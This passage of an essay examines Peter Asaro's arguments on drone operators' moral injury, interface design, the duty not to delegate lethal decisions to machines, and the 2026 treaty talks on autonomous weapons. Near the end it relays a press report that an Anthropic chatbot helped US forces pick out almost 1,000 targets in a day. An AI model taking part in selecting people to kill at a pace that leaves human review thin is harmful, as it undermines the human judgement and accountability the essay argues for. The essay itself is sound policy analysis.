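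Later figures are similar. Devitt cites a 2019 Air Force study in which 6.15 per cent of drone pilots had PTSD, and cautions that most pilots do their job without developing PTSD or moral injury. The true rates may be higher, because a diagnosis can harm a military career and people on active duty have reason to play down their symptoms.

These surveys mostly measure PTSD and general distress, but Asaro's programme needs data on moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done or witnessed what one believes to be wrong. PTSD involves symptoms such as intrusive memories and heightened arousal, and a person can have it without any sense of having done wrong, so PTSD rates don't measure moral injury. The surveys also attributed much of the crews' general distress to long hours and changing shifts. If tired operators make worse moral decisions, modelling the moral user might lead to better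 shift schedules before it leads to a better interface.

Still, there are good reasons to think the screen matters. Drone crews often watch a person for hours before an attack and then stay to assess the damage, which can mean counting bodies. Longo argues that distance may add to the moral weight of this work, because operators see people closely but cannot help them, and lack the sense of permission that soldiers get from being in danger themselves. He also describes operators who feel remorse although they broke no rule, and others who come to distrust their organisation because they doubt the criteria built into its systems. An interface that explained those criteria might reduce the distrust, but could do little about the remorse.

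### Whether recognition restrains

Adelman (2020), in *The Limits of Recognition*, doubts that making the people on a screen more vividly human would save them, though this is an obvious remedy if the screen can create a moral buffer. She criticises anti-drone activism, which she thinks assumes that operators kill because they do not see their victims as people. She accepts that failing to see somebody as human may make killing easier, but denies that seeing them as human must make it harder, since a drone crew's first step in recognising a target is to recognise a shape as a living person.

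Adelman's evidence is weaker than her logic. She cites a high rate of PTSD among operators as a sign that they understand what they are doing, but the rates above are not high by military standards, and distress afterwards does not show what an operator felt before firing. *Predator*, the memoir of the former drone pilot Matt Martin, gives a better illustration. Martin had already fired a missile when he noticed two boys on one bicycle in its path, and he remembered carrying his sister on his own handlebars. He felt for the boys at once, but it was too late to save them. An alert a minute earlier that somebody was approaching would have helped more than any amount of empathy.

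Empathy is also selective. Adelman draws on the philosopher Kelly Oliver's argument that people recognise others only to the extent that those others remind them of themselves. A display that relied on empathy might therefore protect a child on a bicycle better than an innocent man whose clothes and habits seemed unfamiliar to the crew.

This is a serious objection to designing for empathy, but Asaro only listed empathy among the things to investigate. Researchers could find that it does little good or distorts decisions. Restraint is also not always the right result, since holding fire can lead to deaths too. Adelman complains more broadly that concern with the operator's conscience distracts from the policies behind drone warfare. Asaro largely agrees. He has said that neither more ethical soldiers nor more ethical robots would make wars more ethical.

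### Engagement without injury

A fuller view of the people on the screen could also harm the operator. In contrast to Asaro, Scott Fitzsimmons and Karina Singha suggested reducing operators' exposure to traumatic images. Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 9 psychopathologies of the drone* (2013) calls this proposal "truly eye-popping", an understandable reaction because an operator who sees less of the harm may take less account of it.

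Devitt borrows Aristotle's idea of a virtue as a mean between two vices, and places moral engagement between moral disengagement and moral injury. Operators who are morally disengaged lack a sense of responsibility, while those with moral injury take on more responsibility than their part in a large system warrants. To encourage moral engagement, Devitt suggests methods that social media companies use to protect content moderators. Software could assess some of the damage after an attack, limit how long anyone watches disturbing footage, or divide the footage among a team so that no one person sees it all.

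This works best if designers separate the time before an attack from the time after it. Before firing, an operator needs to see whatever bears on the decision, however upsetting. Afterwards, somebody has to establish what happened, but it need not be the operator, and it need not take hours of footage. The drawback is that operators who never see the results of their attacks cannot learn from their mistakes. A short factual report of who died might let them learn at less risk to themselves, though nobody seems to have tested this with drone crews.

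Devitt leaves each country and its armed forces to decide how much of the harm operators should experience. That is realistic, but a military that needs crews to keep flying has an interest in setting the level low.

### What counts as a better decision

The fifth step requires a measure of whether a lethal decision has become more ethical, and researchers have not agreed on one. Counting civilian deaths is a start, but an operator can reduce them to zero by never firing, and a careful decision can still end badly. Felt responsibility is also inadequate by itself. In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, the people who decided most accurately felt least responsible, so ranking the interfaces by accuracy would reverse their ranking by felt responsibility. The cadets in the study by Tossell and colleagues clearly changed their minds, but no statistical test can show whether their new views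 were better.

Researchers can make progress without a complete measure. In a simulation they know who the civilians are, so they can count how often operators identify them correctly and notice one arriving late. They can also check whether an operator's view of an acceptable loss changes when only the wording on the screen is different, which would be a defect under almost any moral theory. Longo recommends that systems record the reasons available to the operator at the time as well as the outcome, so that reviewers can distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. Tests like these could show that one display is worse than another, but they would not settle a dispute between two well-informed operators about how many civilian deaths a target is worth.

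## Judging whether a person controls the use of force

A better interface can improve a lethal decision only if a person makes that decision. When asked in the 2010 interview whether international law could require his approach, Asaro replied that states should ban all autonomous lethal systems and insist on "significant human involvement" in the rest. He left it to negotiators to define that phrase.

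In September 2009 Asaro founded ICRAC with the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. They called for talks on prohibiting armed autonomous machines and wrote in their mission statement that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Asaro set out a full argument for that claim in 2012.

### The duty not to delegate

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, rests the case for a ban on human rights and the laws of war. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

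1. Everyone has a right to life, which others may override only under limited conditions, even in war.
2. A killing is therefore legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, so somebody has to determine that those conditions hold in the case at hand.
3. That determination takes interpretation and judgement, because the laws of war do not work like a sorting rule.
4. Whoever makes it must be able to bear responsibility for it. An officer can pass the authority to a subordinate and supervise them, but a machine cannot be responsible for anything.
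5. So nobody may let a machine start using lethal force unless a human being has determined, in each and every case, that the force is legitimate.

Asaro's third step relies on guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) about when civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A householder who shoots at looters during a battle does not meet the last condition and stays protected, so someone has to judge his intent to distinguish him from a fighter.

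This is a good reason to doubt the machines of 2012, but a later machine might make such decisions acceptably well. Asaro therefore separates whether a machine could do so from whether it should make them at all. He thinks it should not, however well it performs, and his argument for this depends on the fourth step.

Asaro defends the duty partly by comparison with courts. Due process gives people a right to have other people question the rules and how they apply, and he argues that software cannot take over that role. The comparison is weak in war, where enemy soldiers get no hearing and an attacker may generally kill them in their sleep. Asaro also argues that the duty is already implicit in the laws of war, since they are addressed to human beings. But the diplomats who wrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949 had no other kind of combatant to address, so their wording is poor evidence that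 they meant to exclude machines.

The appeal to responsibility is stronger. If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, its commander may escape blame for what would otherwise have been a war crime. A critic could answer that the law should hold the commander liable, and Asaro had partly accepted this in his interview. He thought that if people send robots to destroy a particular target, and really are held responsible when it turns out to be a school, it makes little difference that they used robots instead of a missile.

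Because of that concession, it matters what counts as a "case". A commander who sends a robot to destroy one building has decided on that attack. If the order is instead to destroy any tank the robot finds in a valley that day, the commander has decided on a type of target, a place and a time, but not on any particular tank. The second robot is autonomous by Asaro's definition, because it selects its own targets. A government that wants such weapons can argue that the commander's order was the human decision.

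If a machine made fewer mistakes than people, Asaro would have it advise a person, and he cites his 2009 article for how to design such a system. This keeps some of the machine's accuracy but perhaps not all of it. A person who never overrules the machine only approves its decisions, but one who does overrule it will sometimes kill someone it would have spared. In Skitka's experiment, the students with an aid got only about one more event in 100 right than they would have by always obeying it. Asaro has to show that a good interface can improve on this, or accept some additional deaths in order to keep the decision with a person.

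Asaro thinks the person must be accountable and have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, so having a human present is not enough. He describes a poorly trained person at a screen who has to verify a stream of designated targets and press a button for each. He writes that someone in that position may be "no better than an automaton" and calls it irresponsible to design systems that make such conditions more likely.

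In 2012, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. They thought that these weapons were inevitable and would arrive in small steps, and that precise ones might spare civilians. Asaro replied that no technology is inevitable, and that small steps towards an unacceptable result are a reason to draw a line early. He expected some states to break a ban, but pointed out that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions had made those weapons harder to sell at a profit and to use without repercussions.

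In the interview, Asaro attributed the landmine treaty's success to outrage over maimed children, and to politicians' chance to look good and save money by giving up a weapon that hardly affected the balance of power. States that expect a large military advantage from autonomous weapons have no such incentive, which makes the treaty a less encouraging precedent.

### A decision divided among many people

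The 2012 argument assumes that the person who decides can be identified, which is often difficult with drones. In his 2013 study of drone crews, Asaro examined how management methods had broken the crews' work into parts. The methods ranged from Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of splitting labour into small measured tasks, to the corporate "re-engineering" of later decades. The military had also divided the decision to use lethal force among individuals in the chain of command whom it designated as responsible.

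In *Drone geographies*, Gregory describes how the US Air Force spreads the work of drone operations across several countries. Crews in or near the conflict zone handle take-off and landing. A flight crew in the United States then usually takes control, through a satellite link to Germany and a cable across the Atlantic. Senior officers and military lawyers monitor the operation from Qatar, while image analysts in the United States study the video. In *24/7*, Elish (2018) also studied drone warfare through its divisions of labour, after fourteen months of fieldwork among people who deployed, planned or assessed Air Force drone operations.

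The name of Asaro's method, "modelling the moral user", implies a single user, which is awkward when several people make the judgements behind an attack. The pilot is the obvious user, but as with the F-16 pilots in Ekelhof's study, other people have already made many of those judgements by the time the pilot sees a target.

There is also a problem that no individual display would reveal. Suppose an attack is justified only if four people are all correct: one about who the man is, one about whether he is a lawful target, one about the risk to civilians, and one about whether anything has changed since. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

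0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The people involved in an attack can each honestly report being fairly sure, without any of them noticing that the attack has about a one in three chance of being a mistake. In practice, their errors are rarely independent, since a lawyer who works from an analyst's mistaken description will repeat the mistake.

Dividing the work also has advantages. A lawyer or a second analyst may stop an attack that a tired crew would have carried out, provided they look at the evidence and not just at a colleague's summary. Designers could extend Asaro's method to study everyone in the chain, paying particular attention to what gets lost when one person hands a judgement to the next. That would be a much larger project than redesigning a cockpit, and it would require the armed forces to change their procedures as well as their screens.

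### Interactions that perhaps nobody should design

In "Modeling the Moral User" (2009), Asaro took the weapon as given and asked how to design it well. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), he questioned that assumption for police robots. Police officers may use force, sometimes lethal force, to keep the peace and protect people from an immediate threat. A robot that did so would have to interact with the person it might injure or kill. Asaro's "deadly design problem" is how to design that interaction, or whether to rule it out.

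Asaro accepts that engineers might build a robot that recognises raised hands, but the legal guidelines on police use of force involve much subtler matters, which he considers a serious obstacle. He therefore calls on researchers in human-robot interaction to adopt a moratorium on designing any robot that uses violent and lethal force against people, and to consider codes and laws that would prohibit such robots.

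The paper is about automating force, but read literally, the moratorium would also cover a robot that an officer operates remotely. This would go further than the 2012 duty, which permits remote-controlled weapons if a person properly decides whether to use force. The moratorium is also in tension with the 2009 proposal, which needs someone to design the better interface. The two are compatible if designers improve weapons already in service and refuse to help create new kinds. A moratorium among researchers would not stop a manufacturer with its own engineers, though it might make the product less respectable.

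### Whether a remote operator can be responsible

Asaro wants a person in the loop partly because it makes clear who is morally responsible. In *The cubicle warrior* (2010), Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est doubt that having a person there makes this clear. They argue that people are responsible only for what they understand they are doing, and that remote warfare conditions operators to dehumanise the enemy, so that they become morally disengaged and no longer know enough to decide responsibly. Royakkers and van Est expect altered images, ethical rules built into the machine and faster decisions to make this worse, until nobody can reasonably hold the operator responsible.

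Their premise about operators is too general. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* criticises writers who portray drone crews in nearly absolute terms, as either traumatised heroes or "gung-ho joystick warriors". The diaries that Rauch and Ansari collected fit neither picture. Some operators may well be as disengaged as Royakkers and van Est fear, but that claim needs evidence about the particular crew and system.

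Asaro's position has shifted somewhat. In his interview he said that the distance created by remote control reduces the moral weight of lethal decisions. In 2012 he emphasised that removing soldiers from immediate danger avoids many of the pressures that cause mistakes. Both may be true, since a person can be less frightened and also less troubled by killing.

He also accepts part of the objection. He says that people who decide in haste, under extreme stress or without enough information are less responsible for the result, though others still hold them accountable. Some of the blame then belongs to whoever designed or ordered the arrangement. This reply is reasonable only if somebody pursues the designers and commanders, because otherwise the operator has an excuse and nobody else faces consequences.

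### Whether people are too slow

Another objection is that war is becoming too fast for human decisions. Asaro answers with an example from the 1980s, when supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, argued that the response should be automatic because people could not react in time. He thinks this argument is persuasive only because people imagine an emergency and forget that the system could malfunction.

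Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emergency too fast for people to handle occurs once in 1,000 years, and that an automatic system would prevent disaster four times out of five. On average, the system would prevent 0.8 disasters per 1,000 years. If it also had a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing an equally bad disaster by mistake, it would cause an average of two over the same period. People would be safer without it, even though it works well in the emergencies it was designed for.

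The answer depends on the emergency being rare. A warship under attack may face several missiles in an afternoon, and an automatic defence that sometimes fails could still save far more lives than are lost when it fails. Asaro seems to recognise this, because in 2012 he listed anti-missile defences among the borderline cases that a treaty might exempt. The objection is much weaker for drones that watch a person for hours.

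A system's design can also leave operators short of time. Asaro noted in his interview that developers wanted one soldier to control several robots at once, which leads to overload and mistakes. Engineers can then cite the mistakes as a reason to remove the soldier. An armed force that says its operators are too slow should first have to show that it has not given them too much to do.

### Where the standard stands in late 2026

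Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's work a basis for negotiations.

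The experts' final text is weaker than many of those states wanted. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*, American and Russian diplomats deleted several provisions on the last day. These included the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, the requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack, and references to explainability and traceability. The text still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but without those provisions an assessor has little to check. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

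"Meaningful human control" has no agreed legal definition, and not all its supporters want what Asaro wants. In its statement *Autonomous weapons* (18 November 2026), the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve such control. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would permit others if their targets, area, duration and scale are limited and a person supervises them and can intervene. This is much the same as Asaro's duty for attacks on people, but more permissive for attacks on tanks or missiles, because a person would not have to decide on each one.

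The Pentagon's 2023 directive uses a different phrase, requiring "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. It does not specify what level is appropriate, so a commander's decision to release a weapon into an area might be enough. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September. The meaning of "autonomous weapons" is also disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers this lack of agreement a critical gap.

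Political support for rules was broad that autumn. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But the Convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva the following month, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that states weakened the proposal over the final night. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

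Løvold, who favours a treaty, regards this as a failure and expects serious efforts to move elsewhere. The states have at least committed to developing rules, but Russia and the United States can each veto any step towards making them binding.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave remote-controlled ones lawful, subject to the ordinary laws of war. The deleted provision on reviewing targets would have been more relevant to the crews of remote-controlled weapons than most of the text, because software increasingly proposes the targets. IANS repeats the *Post*'s report that a chatbot made by Anthropic helped American forces pick out almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked in parallel, so the figure does not prove that anyone rushed, but at that rate an assessor needs to know more than that a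 person approved each target.

### Questions for an assessor

Asaro's writings contain most of the questions an assessor would need to ask about a weapon system, though he never arranged them as a test.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Does the person who decides know what the target is, who is nearby and how reliable the information is? | Asaro's interview and his 2012 article |
| Does that person have the time and training to deliberate? | Asaro's 2012 article |
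| Can that person refuse, and does the weapon then hold fire? | Cummings's account of the Patriot's veto, and the "pseudo-choice" that Faas and colleagues describe |
| Can an investigator trace the attack to people who will answer for it? | Accountability from Asaro; traceability from the deleted treaty language |
| Does anyone consider the attack as a whole? | An inference from Asaro's 2013 study |
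| Should anyone build the system? | Asaro's 2016 paper |

A manufacturer can answer most of these questions favourably on paper, so an assessor should watch people use the system. One approach is to plant known civilians among the recommended targets in an exercise and count how many the operators reject. If they reject few, they are not checking the recommendations. A low rejection rate in service is harder to interpret, because the recommendations may simply be good. Repeating the exercise at different speeds would help to separate lack of time from lack of knowledge. If operators caught 18 of 20 planted errors at ten recommendations an hour and only 9 at forty, the faster pace would probably explain the drop.

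An operator's authority to refuse is harder to test in an exercise, where refusing has no consequences. An assessor could look at what happened to operators who declined to fire on real missions. If they had to explain themselves to a superior and those who fired did not, other operators will have learned to follow the recommendation, even if the manual gives them the right to refuse.
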